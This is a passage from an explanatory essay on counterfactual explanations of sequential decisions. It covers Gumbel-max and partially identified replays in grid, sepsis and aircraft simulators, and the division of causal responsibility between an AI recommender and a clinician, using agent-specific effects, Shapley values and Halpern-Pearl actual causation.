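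The sepsis results depend on how badly the recorded episode ended. Kazemi and colleagues simulated patients for 10 steps, with rewards from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge. In a suboptimal episode, which ended with the patient neither dead nor discharged, a horizon of 3 was enough to reach the best achievable value. In a catastrophic episode, a better outcome required a much longer horizon. They explain that a patient's outcome depends heavily on the first few treatments, and that changing those usually leads to states far from the recorded ones.

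The record also stops being useful once the recorded patient dies, because the only possible next state in the record is then death, and the remaining steps cannot inform a replay in which the patient is alive. The same is true of the grid after step 3. This is awkward for a method meant to explain failures, since the worst failures tend to leave the shortest informative records. The sepsis comparison has only one episode of each kind, so it illustrates the pattern but does not show how common it is.

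### A test that depends on labels

The test for one-step influence is pass or fail, and a record can pass whether its effect is large or tiny, as two examples show. In the sepsis example with four outcomes, observing outcome 2 raised its probability under the second action from 0.25 to 0.77. In an example from Lally and colleagues, the record could have led to state 0, 1 or 2 and led to state 1, while the alternative leads to state 0 or 2 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65.

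The test can also be passed trivially. In the therapy study, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a small imaginary count to every transition, so after any theme a patient could move from any band to any other. All state-action pairs then share all their next states, and every replay has one-step influence at every step. Without such counts, a transition missing from a small dataset would look impossible, and two pairs might seem to share no next states only because the data are sparse.

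More seriously, the test depends on how the modeler labels the states. If the possible next states are "recovered" and "died," the Gumbel-max model gives a 0.4 chance that B would have saved the patient who died under treatment A. If the state also records which treatment the patient had, "recovered after A" and "recovered after B" are different states. The two treatments then no longer share a next state, and the answer for the same patient becomes 0.7, the ordinary recovery rate under B.

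In the first model of that example, where a hidden severity determines who recovers, the answer is 0.4 under either labeling, because a death under A is evidence of a severe illness in both cases. The loss of influence therefore comes from the Gumbel-max model, which gives each labeled state its own independent noise. Lally and colleagues have since proved that, when no next states are shared, other causal models that fit the same data can give counterfactual probabilities that differ from the ordinary ones.

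The epidemic model has the same weakness. A disease that spread unusually fast among ten people would presumably also have spread fast among nine. But a population of nine has different labels, so in the Gumbel-max model, the fast spread among ten does not make fast spread among nine any more likely.

### Wrong, or only less personal?

Kazemi and colleagues describe counterfactuals without influence as erroneously disconnected from the observation. If the Gumbel-max model is correct, "erroneously" is too strong. When a record contains no information about a step, the ordinary probabilities are the right ones to use, even though they make the prediction less personalized. Lally and colleagues make this argument themselves about their three-state example, where the record doesn't favor state 0 or state 2, so the probabilities should have stayed at 0.4 and 0.6.

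An uninformed step may even be more useful, because it contains no hindsight about how chance played out, so advice based on it applies equally well to the next case. "Vaccinate the first patient" is good advice for any outbreak that begins with one infected person. It is also certain to have worked in this one, because the model gives a probability of 1 that vaccinating the only infected person leaves nobody infected, and an event with probability 1 stays certain under every causal model that fits the data. The influence constraint thus rules out the one change with no causal uncertainty.

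If the Gumbel-max model is incorrect, an uninformed prediction can be wrong about the individual case. Suppose hidden severity determines who recovers. With the treatment included in the labels, the Gumbel-max model gives every patient treated with A a 0.7 chance of recovery under B. This prediction is right on average across all patients treated with A, and Lally and colleagues use the same kind of average to check their own method. But people mostly ask for explanations of bad outcomes, and B would have saved only 40 percent of the patients who died under A. A hospital that reviewed only its deaths would greatly overestimate how many B could have prevented.

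Limiting the horizon can keep the search away from steps where this error might occur, but it does not correct the error. It also does not show whether a record contains no information or the model has discarded the information it contains.

Another argument for staying close to the record is that information there is more reliable. In *Advancing AI Safety* (2025), an article from STAI CDT, the British doctoral program where Lally studies, she describes the work as finding out which parts of an agent's environment we can learn about from an observation, so that the search can focus on areas with reliable information. Kazemi and colleagues similarly compare their constraint to methods that keep a learned policy close to the one that produced its training data. This would be a good reason for caution in a hospital, where the transition probabilities for unusual treatments are poorly known.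 Their experiments, however, assume that all transition probabilities are known exactly. Where probabilities are estimated, the search should stay close to the whole dataset rather than to one patient's record, because a treatment far from what that patient received may still be well documented in thousands of others.

An analyst could use the one-step test without forbidding anything, by marking which steps of an explanation draw on the record and which are general predictions. A doctor would then know which parts are specific to this patient. Three of the five researchers, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, have since moved away from the constraint. The method they published in October 2026 keeps a change budget but has no influence horizon.

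## Grid, sepsis and aircraft models: when the true causal model is unknown

Most replays of discrete states so far have relied on the Gumbel-max model, which no data can confirm. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti instead compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any causal model consistent with the MDP could give, an approach known as partial identification. They then look for action changes that would have helped even under the least favorable of those models. Lally and colleagues presented the method in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and in October 2026 extended it to transition probabilities estimated from limited data.

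### From response patterns to a formula

For each value of the noise, a causal model of one step specifies the next state for every state and action. Two noise values that give the same next state in every case are interchangeable, so one can describe any causal model by listing the possible response patterns and giving each a probability. Junzhe Zhang, Jin Tian and Elias Bareinboim developed this description in 2022 and call it a canonical causal model. The four kinds of patient in the example of treatments A and B form a small canonical model, with their shares as the probabilities.

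Linear programming then finds the range by minimizing and maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the patterns, which are constrained to reproduce every transition probability of the MDP. The sum adds the probabilities of the patterns that would produce both the recorded next state and the counterfactual outcome in question. Dividing it by the probability of the recorded step gives the counterfactual probability.

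The difficulty is that there are too many patterns for any computer to list. With *n* states and *m* actions there are *n*^(*nm*) patterns at every step, so a 4 × 4 grid with four moves has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷.

Lally and colleagues prove that the list is unnecessary. The range for one state-action pair depends only on the transition probabilities of that pair and of the recorded pair, because one can fill in the responses for all other pairs afterward without changing the range.

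The formula follows from how much two groups must overlap. Let *p* be the probability of the recorded next state under the recorded action, and *q* the ordinary probability of the counterfactual outcome under the alternative. Noise values that produce the recorded result make up a share *p* of the total, and those that would produce the counterfactual outcome make up a share *q*. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller share. If *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, it must be at least *p* + *q* − 1. Dividing by *p* gives

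lowest probability = max(0, (*p* + *q* − 1)/*p*)

highest probability = min(1, *q*/*p*).

These limits are exact if the two state-action pairs share no possible next state, or if the analyst assumes nothing beyond the MDP. Ang Li and Judea Pearl had published equivalent limits in 2024.

For the patient who died under treatment A, *p* is 0.5 and *q*, the recovery rate under B, is 0.7. The formula gives a range from 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to 1, the same as in the earlier table.

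The range depends heavily on how likely the recorded step was:

| Chance of the recorded step (*p*) | Range for an outcome with an ordinary probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 or less | 0 to 1 |

If a step was certain to happen, observing it gives no information about the noise, so every causal model gives the counterfactual outcome its ordinary probability. The models can differ most when the step was surprising, which is a problem because people mostly ask for an explanation when something has gone unexpectedly wrong.

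### Assumptions that narrow the range

Ranges of 0 to 1 at several steps in a row leave little to plan with. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, from Oberst and Sontag. The other is their own, counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity of the two-treatment example and has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the replay than it ordinarily is.
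- An outcome that could have occurred, but did not, cannot be more likely in the replay than it ordinarily is.

They motivate it with the three-state example mentioned earlier. The recorded step started in state 0 and could have led to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The alternative is to start in state 1, which ordinarily leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. With no assumptions, states 0 and 2 could each have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1, and stability does not narrow the range. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65, although state 2 could have occurred in the recorded step and did not.

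The race between outcomes explains the increase. State 1 arrived first, at some time *t*, so states 0 and 2 had not arrived by then. Starting from state 1 multiplies state 0's arrival time by 0.75 and state 2's by 0.5, so state 2 can arrive from 0.5*t* onward, but state 0 only from 0.75*t*. The chance that state 2 does not arrive between those two times is e^(−0.15*t*), which averages 1/1.15 ≈ 0.87. State 0 then arrives first with probability 0.4, so its overall probability is 0.87 × 0.4 ≈ 0.35.

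Under counterfactual monotonicity, neither state's counterfactual probability can exceed its ordinary probability. The two must add up to 1, so they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

The patient who died under treatment A could have recovered but did not, so the chance that B would have saved this patient is at most 0.7. This narrows the range from 0.4–1 to 0.4–0.7. Oberst and Sontag's definition of stability would narrow it to 0.4 alone, because it also covers patients who recovered under A and implies that none of them would have died under B. Lally and colleagues apply both assumptions only to the recorded result, which allows more causal models.

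The limit of 0.7 can be wrong. Suppose half of all patients carry a strain of bacteria that A always cures, and the other half carry a strain that A never cures. B cures everyone with the second strain and 40 percent of those with the first. A then cures 50 percent of patients and B cures 70 percent, as before. But if a patient dies under A, they must have had the second strain, so B would certainly have worked. Counterfactual monotonicity rules out this model, although doctors often switch drugs for this reason. Lally and colleagues say that users can drop the assumptions if an expert judges that they do not apply. They give formulas for keeping only stability and for dropping both assumptions.

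The assumptions also make the range depend on how states are labeled, the same problem as in the epidemic case. If the state includes which treatment the patient had, A and B no longer share any next state, so the assumptions no longer narrow the range and it returns to 0.4–1. Without the assumptions, the range is 0.4–1 under either labeling.

### Planning for the worst case

An MDP with ranges in place of exact transition probabilities is called an interval MDP. Applying the formulas at every step of an episode produces a counterfactual MDP of this kind. The planning algorithm works backward from the last step, as in the therapy study, but evaluates each action under the least favorable probabilities within the ranges:

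*V*(*s*, *t*) = max over *a* of { *R*(*s*, *a*) + min over allowed *P* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*, *t* + 1) }.

The minimum comes from giving each next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigning the remaining probability to the worst next states first, each up to its upper limit.

Lally and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small MDP. The process starts in state 0. The recorded action was the first one, and the process stayed in state 0.

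| Next state | Reward there | First action | Second action | Second action, given the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 to 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.2 to 0.82 |

The first action is the better choice when planning ahead, with an average reward of 1.4 against 1.02 for the second. In the replay, the first action leads to state 0 again and earns nothing. For the second action, stability rules out state 1. The lowest allowed probabilities of states 0 and 2 add up to 0.38, and in the worst case the remaining 0.62 goes to state 0, the worse of the two. This gives probabilities of 0.8 for state 0 and 0.2 for state 2, with an average reward of 0.2. The second action would therefore have been better on average under every allowed causal model, even though the gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.82. The worst case is still 0.2 without either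 assumption, so this conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Worst-case planning favors the recorded actions because, in a recorded state, the recorded action has a known result, while the algorithm assumes the worst about every alternative. Kazemi and colleagues had to impose closeness to the record as a constraint, but here it follows from the uncertainty. If an explanation changes nothing, then no change was guaranteed to help on average, but the original decisions may still have been wrong.

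The planning is also more cautious than it needs to be, because the worst case can use a different causal model at each step. A drug presumably works by the same mechanism throughout treatment.

### How much the choice of model mattered

Lally and colleagues compared their policies with Gumbel-max policies in five simulated environments. Two are versions of the 4 × 4 grid with a dangerous cell. The agent moves in its chosen direction 90 percent of the time in the quiet version and 40 percent of the time in the noisy one. Frozen Lake is another small grid, with several holes. In the aircraft model, two planes approach each other, and the agent makes one climb, descend or hold its altitude. The sepsis model is Oberst and Sontag's simulator with rewards between −1,000 and 1,000 at each step.

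In each environment they recorded 100 episodes under a random policy and computed both kinds of counterfactual policy for each episode. They then calculated the lowest average total reward that each policy could have under any allowed causal model. The table also shows the average width of the probability ranges and the time needed to build the counterfactual MDP:

| Environment | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | Average width of ranges | Seconds, robust | Seconds, Gumbel-max |
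|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet grid | 346 | 304 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 56 |
| Noisy grid | −81.4 | −230 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 54.5 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85.4 | 0.14 | 688 | 2,940 |
| Frozen Lake | 37.3 | 2.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Aircraft | −99.0 | −221 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 74.3 |

The robust policy was certain to do at least as well as the others in this comparison, because it is by definition the policy with the best worst case. The experiment shows how large the difference is. In the quiet grid, where the ranges are narrow, choosing the wrong causal model lowers the reward only slightly. In sepsis it can lower the reward by more than 1,700 points, nearly the difference between a death and a discharge at one step. The results vary widely from episode to episode, with a standard deviation of 2,860 for the Gumbel-max policy in sepsis, but the differences are statistically significant in all five environments.

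The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Gumbel-max policies. The Gumbel-max model can violate counterfactual monotonicity, as in the three-state example, so the allowed models may exclude the one for which those policies are best. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap. When Lally and colleagues removed both assumptions on 100 new episodes, the robust policy's worst case fell only from 1,640 to 1,630 in sepsis and from −84.5 to −102 in the noisy grid. It fell further in the aircraft model, from −104 to −187.

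The assumptions hardly narrowed the ranges either. In the noisy grid, the average width was 0.65 with no assumptions, 0.64 with stability and 0.55 with both. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions do not exclude too many causal models. It also means that the assumptions do little to narrow the wide ranges they were meant to address. The low average for sepsis is less reassuring than it looks, because each treatment can lead to many next states, most of them unlikely, and unlikely outcomes tend to have narrower ranges.

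The method built counterfactual MDPs 4 to 251 times as fast as the Gumbel-max method, which has to draw random samples. But the largest speedups were on the small grids, and they may be due more to programming than to the mathematics. In the October tests, a Gumbel-max version was slightly faster than the method on all three small grids. It was much slower on the aircraft model, taking 293 seconds compared with 10, and Lally and colleagues found it too slow to run on the sepsis model.

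### Single episodes

The method behaves differently from one episode to another, which the averages don't show. For a few chosen episodes, Lally and colleagues drew 200 causal models at random from the allowed set and ran 10,000 replays in each.

In the noisy grid, one episode was slightly worse than it could have been, and another narrowly avoided the dangerous cell. The robust policy kept the recorded actions in both, because no change was guaranteed to improve the outcome. Its lowest totals were 19 and 14. The Gumbel-max policy changed some actions and sometimes earned more, but its lowest totals were −88 and −598. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for. A trainer looking for ideas may want to see a riskier change, but a hospital investigating a death should not report such a change as something that would have helped.

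For the sepsis episode that ended in death, Lally and colleagues conclude that neither the robust policy nor the Gumbel-max policy reliably improves on what happened. Any improvement required leaving the recorded path early. The Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but rewards under both policies varied so much that one standard deviation below the average reached −1,000, the reward for death. The lowest totals were −7,150 for the robust policy and −9,050 for the Gumbel-max policy.

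In a milder sepsis episode, the robust policy did clearly better on average than the Gumbel-max policy. Its lowest total was −5,980. Both the preprint and the conference version give the Gumbel-max policy's lowest total as 8,000, but this figure is probably missing a minus sign, because both versions also state that the robust policy's lowest total is never below the Gumbel-max policy's.

### Why worst cases do not add up

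A hospital reviewing many episodes would be mistaken to average the worst cases, as a test by Lally and colleagues illustrates. For a fixed policy in the noisy grid, they calculated the lowest and highest values it could have had in each of 100 recorded episodes. The lowest values averaged −192 and the highest 102.

The policy's true average is −40.1. As in the sepsis audit, this average is the same under every causal model that fits the MDP. Lally and colleagues present the test as a check that their ranges contain the true value, which they do. The ranges are so wide because each episode has its own worst causal model, and no single model is the worst for all of them. An ordinary run of the policy in the MDP precisely answers a question about the average patient without any replay, so the ranges are useful only for questions about a particular episode.

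### Adding the uncertainty from limited data

The conference paper assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. The October paper replaces each one with a confidence interval computed from recorded episodes. To be 90 percent sure that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, Lally and colleagues divide the 10 percent chance of error equally among the uncertain transitions. With 100 uncertain transitions, each interval needs 99.9 percent confidence.

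They then take the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over every MDP within the intervals and every causal model allowed for each MDP. In the two-treatment example, suppose a trial with about 400 patients per treatment puts the death rate under A between 0.45 and 0.55, and the recovery rate under B between 0.65 and 0.75. Without further assumptions, the lowest chance that B would have saved the patient falls from 0.4 to (0.45 + 0.65 − 1)/0.45 ≈ 0.22, while the highest remains 1.

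If there is at least a 90 percent chance that the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the ranges in the counterfactual MDP contain all the true counterfactual probabilities, because the formulas give correct ranges whenever the intervals are correct. This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the bacteria example describes the real disease, counterfactual monotonicity is false, and the ranges can exclude the true probabilities no matter how many patients are in the data.

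An experiment in the quiet grid separates the two kinds of uncertainty. For a fixed policy with a true average of 333, the average lowest and highest values were:

| Episodes used to estimate the MDP | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times more data removed most of the statistical uncertainty, but the remaining 138 points come from not knowing the causal model.

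In the worst case, policies computed from 100,000 episodes scored −21.9 in the noisy grid and −24.6 in the aircraft model, compared with −21.1 and −11.1 for policies computed from the exact probabilities. Gumbel-max policies that also allowed for sampling error scored −56.6 and −78.3. In these environments, with that much data, choosing the wrong causal model was therefore a bigger risk than misestimating the transition probabilities.

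### How many decisions had to change

The therapy method fixes the change budget *k* and looks for the best outcome. The October paper turns the question around. It sets a target λ for the total reward and looks for the smallest number of changes that would have reached it. A minimal robust counterfactual intervention is a policy that meets two conditions:

1. It changes at most *k* actions in any replay, and its average total reward is at least λ even in the worst case.
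2. No policy that is limited to fewer changes can guarantee this.

The algorithm combines worst-case planning with the counter from the therapy study. It increases the budget from zero, computes the best worst-case value at each step, and stops when that value reaches λ. With the inequalities reversed, it finds the fewest changes that would have turned a success into a failure, and so identifies the actions on which the success depended.

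In one grid episode, the agent ended up in the dangerous cell (here a fire). With one change allowed, the policy alters the second move so that the agent heads back toward the start. The agent then avoids the fire in most replays but reaches the goal in none. With two changes allowed, the policy alters the move that led into the fire, and the agent reaches the goal in more than 60 percent of replays. These replays used a causal model chosen to be unfavorable to the policy.

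The two explanations change different moves, so which move counts as the mistake depends on whether the agent should have stayed safe or succeeded. The guarantee also concerns an average, so up to 40 percent of the replays can still fall short of the goal even under the policy with two changes.

Lally and colleagues repeated the search on 100 episodes in each environment. With intervals estimated from data, the method returned only slightly more changes than with exact probabilities. The Gumbel-max version often returned fewer changes than a guarantee requires, especially in the quiet grid and the aircraft model. Its lower number would be correct if the Gumbel-max model were true. But a pilot who hears that one different decision would have prevented a collision will probably take this as a fact about the collision, when it may hold only under one of many causal models that fit the same data.

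### What the method requires

A hospital would struggle to supply enough data for this method. The main experiments used 100,000 simulated episodes for models with simple states. The rebuilt AI Clinician had 20,090 admissions to cover 18,750 combinations of state and action. The therapy study had 73 patients and 275 possible transitions between bands. Dividing a 10 percent chance of error among 275 transitions makes each interval very wide. If 10 of 25 patients improved after some theme, the interval for the true chance of improvement would run from about 0.11 to 0.75. Causal uncertainty would widen the counterfactual ranges further. With so little data, the method would probably recommend changing nothing for most patients.

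The method also requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. In a grid, this follows from the rules. In a hospital, a transition that is missing from the records may be impossible or merely rare, and the formulas treat the two cases differently. Lally and colleagues mention a way to infer this structure from data, but it requires assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition.

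Both papers handle only discrete states, so an analyst would have to sort intensive-care measurements into ranges again and lose the detail that the continuous method preserves. They also assume no hidden confounders, so in the example of the patients who looked gray, even the worst case calculated from the records could be too optimistic.

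## A clinician and an AI sharing a treatment: who caused the outcome

The methods so far treat all the decisions in an episode as if one decision maker made them. In a hospital, an AI might instead propose treatments that a clinician can accept or replace. If the patient dies, a replay may show that a different early proposal would have led to survival. But the clinician would have reacted to that proposal, and the AI would have reacted to the clinician, so the replay mixes several effects. The other treatment may have been better for the patient, or proposing it may only have prompted the clinician to step in.

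*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) isolates the part of an action's effect that runs through a chosen decision maker. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the whole effect among the decision makers and the patient's successive states.

### Three versions of one episode

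Both papers start from the total counterfactual effect of an action, which is the average outcome of the replays with that action changed, minus the recorded outcome. The SCM covers the decision makers as well as the patient, so each action has its own noise term.

To find how much of the effect of an AI's action runs through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the episode:

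1. The episode as recorded.
2. A replay in which the AI's early action is different and everyone responds as they would have. The analyst notes what the clinician does.
3. A replay in which all the AI's actions are as recorded, but the clinician does what she did in version 2.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 1 is the clinician-specific effect. The AI's alternative action never reaches the patient in version 3, so any improvement comes from the clinician's changed behavior.

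An older tool, the path-specific effect, compares only two versions, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can mislead. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's proposals and steps in only when the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment would change the patient's condition, and so whether she steps in later. Blocking the treatment's direct effect on the patient removes this influence, so the result is always zero. If the analyst leaves it in, the result can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

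### A suggestion that matters only through trust

In a small invented case, an AI suggests a drug at the first step and a clinician gives a drug at the second. The AI suggested drug C, the clinician gave it, and the patient died. The clinician follows the AI's suggestion 80 percent of the time and otherwise gives C, her own preference. She would have given C either way, so the record doesn't show whether she was following the AI this time. Drug E would have saved this patient with probability 0.9.

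If the AI had suggested E, the clinician would have given it with probability 0.8, and the patient would have survived with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is the total effect. In version 3, the suggestion goes back to C but the clinician still acts as if she had seen E, so survival is again 0.72. If the suggestion changes but the drug does not, the patient dies. The suggestion therefore affects survival only through the clinician's response, and it would have no effect if she did not trust the AI.

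Now suppose the hospital's software gives the AI's choice automatically unless the clinician overrides it. She still lets the choice stand 80 percent of the time and otherwise orders C. The total effect is still 0.72. But in version 3 the AI's choice is C again, so the patient gets C whether or not she overrides it. The clinician-specific effect is now zero, although the same patients get the same drugs with the same probabilities.

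The difference is whether accepting the AI's recommendation counts as giving a treatment or as doing nothing. In both papers' sepsis experiments it counts as doing nothing, so a clinician who trusts the AI completely is assigned no part of the effect. Before using such figures to assign responsibility, a hospital would have to settle whether accepting a recommendation is itself a decision.

### Splitting the total effect

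The decomposition paper divides the total effect in two. Let *a* be the alternative action. The outcome is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and the analyst needs three averages:

- *Y*₀, the recorded outcome.
- *Y*₁, the outcome if the original action stays but everyone later acts as they would have after *a*.
- *Y*₂, the outcome if *a* replaces the original action and everyone responds.

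The total effect is *Y*₂ − *Y*₀, which equals (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) + (*Y*₂ − *Y*₁). The first bracket is the part that runs through later decisions. The second is the part that runs through the patient's condition. (Triantafyllou and colleagues define the second part with the opposite sign, call it the reverse state-specific effect, and subtract it.)

The main example is a simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation with antibiotics. If she had overridden it and given vasopressors in place of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The override would have produced about 0.374 of this, or 45.6 percent, by changing what the AI and the clinician did later, and the other 0.446, or 54.4 percent, by changing the patient's condition.

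The two parts always add up to the total, but this is also true of another split. An analyst can first measure the effect *a* would have had if all later actions had stayed as recorded, attribute that to the patient's condition, and attribute the rest to the agents. The two splits can disagree completely. This happens in a hypothetical case where the patient survives only if both the first treatment and the clinician's later response change, and in another where either change alone is enough.

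| | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome if only the later response changes | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome if only the first treatment changes | 0 | 1 |
| Split used by Triantafyllou and colleagues | All through the patient's condition | All through the agents |
| Other split | All through the agents | All through the patient's condition |

When treatments interact, as drugs often do, the percentages therefore depend partly on the order of subtraction. Reporting both splits would show how much.

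### Shares for each agent and each state

The effects through individual agents usually don't add up to the effect through all of them. Suppose survival rises by 0.1 if only the clinician's later actions change, by 0.2 if only the AI's change, and by 0.5 if both do. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.5 with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the amount each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. The clinician adds 0.1 if she joins first and 0.3 if she joins second, so her share is 0.2. The AI adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.3.

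The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, an agent that adds nothing gets nothing, agents that add equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they don't establish what caused the death.

The method divides the part of the effect that runs through the patient's condition among the patient's states. It reveals the noise one step at a time, in order, and records how much each step reduces the variance of the predicted effect. Each state's share is proportional to that reduction. In the main example, the state at step 13 gets nearly all of this part of the effect, because knowing how the patient would have been at that step would remove almost all the uncertainty about it.

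Such a score shows where the prediction is uncertain, not where the treatment worked. An improvement at step 11 that was certain to happen would score zero, however much it helped the patient. If nothing is uncertain, every state scores zero and the method does not divide this part among them. A reviewer could best use the scores to choose which steps of the replay to check.

### The sepsis experiments

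Both papers use a two-agent version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. In each round the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes her own. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the clinician's policy on the simulator's true transition probabilities. They trained the AI's policy on altered probabilities that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors look less effective, so the AI recommended vasopressors too rarely. A trust parameter, μ, sets how readily the clinician accepts recommendations. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

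The first paper tested every alternative action in 100 generated failed episodes at each level of trust. It kept the 9,197 alternatives whose total effect, estimated from 100 replays each, was at least 0.8. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, while the AI-specific effect rose. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40 percent of the selected changes to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the clinician's reactions alone would have achieved most of the improvement. A reviewer who saw only the total effect might have concluded that the AI's original treatment was bad.

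The second paper repeated the analysis with 600 failed episodes and 8,728 alternative actions. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their combined effect by up to 95 percent, while the Shapley shares added up to it exactly, by construction. To score the states, Triantafyllou and colleagues selected 437 actions taken 4 to 10 rounds before the end of an episode. In most episodes, a few states received most of the score.

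Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician-specific effect could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. But calculating the effect requires the clinician's policy, including how often she overrides the AI, so an analyst who can calculate it already knows how much she trusts the AI. The effect also falls to zero at full trust by definition, so seeing this happen confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, but we learn nothing about clinicians from it.

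The first paper also defines the outcome narrowly, as whether a patient who died at some step would still have been alive at that step. A death one round later therefore counts as a success. The second paper uses the same setup and also measures effects on the episode's final state, so its 82 percent probably has the same limitation.

### How far the shares depend on the causal model

Both papers assume noise monotonicity instead of the Gumbel-max model. The analyst ranks all possible values of each variable, and a higher noise value can never produce a lower-ranked outcome. Each ranking gives one definite counterfactual answer. But patient states that combine several vital signs have no natural ranking, and the choice of ranking can change the answer. In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, the two SCMs that disagreed completely were both monotonic and differed only in their ranking.

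Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much wrong assumptions matter in a simulation whose causal model they knew. Six agents move through a small network and try to end up with two at each node. From 500 failed episodes, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.75 and computed each action's effect through every possible group of agents. Errors of up to 0.05 in the assumed rates of the agents' random movement made the estimates only slightly less accurate. Assuming a wrong ranking could cause large errors, though reversing the correct ranking caused comparatively small ones.

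In the sepsis simulator, where the correct ranking is unknown, five other randomly chosen rankings produced similar patterns in both papers. This supports the averages over thousands of actions much more strongly than it supports the 45.6 and 54.4 percent in a single patient's case. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest replacing the single figures with ranges, although the shares would then no longer add up exactly.

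### A planner that gives orders but never acts

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the decomposition in a grid world where a language model, the planner, instructs two trained agents to collect and deliver colored objects. Delivering a pink object earns 180 points and a green one 150. Some colored cells impose random penalties, which are smaller for an agent carrying an object of the same color. In the recorded episode, both agents delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2.

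The researchers then made the second agent pick up a green object against the planner's instructions. The planner reacted by sending the agent to the green delivery point, along a route with lower penalties. In the replay shown in the paper, the total rose to 199.0. The first agent got no share of the effect because it didn't react. The planner also got no share, although it did react, and the second agent got all of the effect that ran through agents. Four states shared the effect that ran through the environment, one for each green cell the second agent crossed.

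A second test instead changed the planner's instruction, telling the second agent to take the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now came through the second agent's response and none directly through the environment. The invented case of the AI that only suggests a drug has the same pattern.

An AI that only gives advice can change the outcome only through someone else's actions, and the method credits the effect to whoever takes those actions. The AI can therefore never receive a share for its reactions. To find out whether the advice mattered, an investigator has to change the advice and measure the total effect.

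### Two fatal doses

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The total counterfactual effect is roughly a graded version of this test. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an AI controls a sedative pump and a clinician gives injections. In the same hour, each gives a dose that would have killed the patient by itself. If either dose had been withheld, the other would still have killed the patient, so by the but-for test neither dose caused the death.

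The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. In the version Halpern published in 2015, one or more actions are an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The actions and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would have been different if those actions had been different and some chosen set of other variables, possibly none, had kept the values they actually had.
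3. No smaller group of those actions meets the second condition.

The two doses together meet all three conditions, so the pair is a cause and each dose is part of that cause. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version lets the analyst also consider some situations that did not occur, such as one without the clinician's dose. The AI's dose would have been decisive in that situation, so it counts as a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so does the clinician's.

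If blame required but-for causation, each party could escape it by showing that the other's dose would have caused the death anyway. American courts have made an exception for this reason, for example when two negligently started fires merged and destroyed a property. Under either version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, both parties are responsible for the death. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern defined a degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action in question. Here *n* is 1, so each party's responsibility is one half. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what each party believed at the time. A clinician who could see the pump's dose is more to blame than one who couldn't, although their injections did the same harm.

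The experiments on shared treatment would miss this case. Changing either dose alone has a total effect of zero, so neither action would pass the threshold of 0.8, and there would be no effect to divide. A search limited to one change would also find nothing. If allowed two changes, it would find both doses, as would Lally and colleagues' search for the fewest changes that guarantee a better result.

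Triantafyllou and colleagues propose using their shares to refine blame. In the example from step 10, they argue that the clinician could be expected to foresee her treatment's effect on the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond later. She would then bear 73.5 percent of the blame for her action. The remaining 26.5 percent corresponds to the effect that runs through the AI's later recommendations, and doesn't reflect the AI's original recommendation of ventilation. Assessing that recommendation requires a separate replay in which the AI recommends vasopressors at step 10.

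### What Article 86 requires

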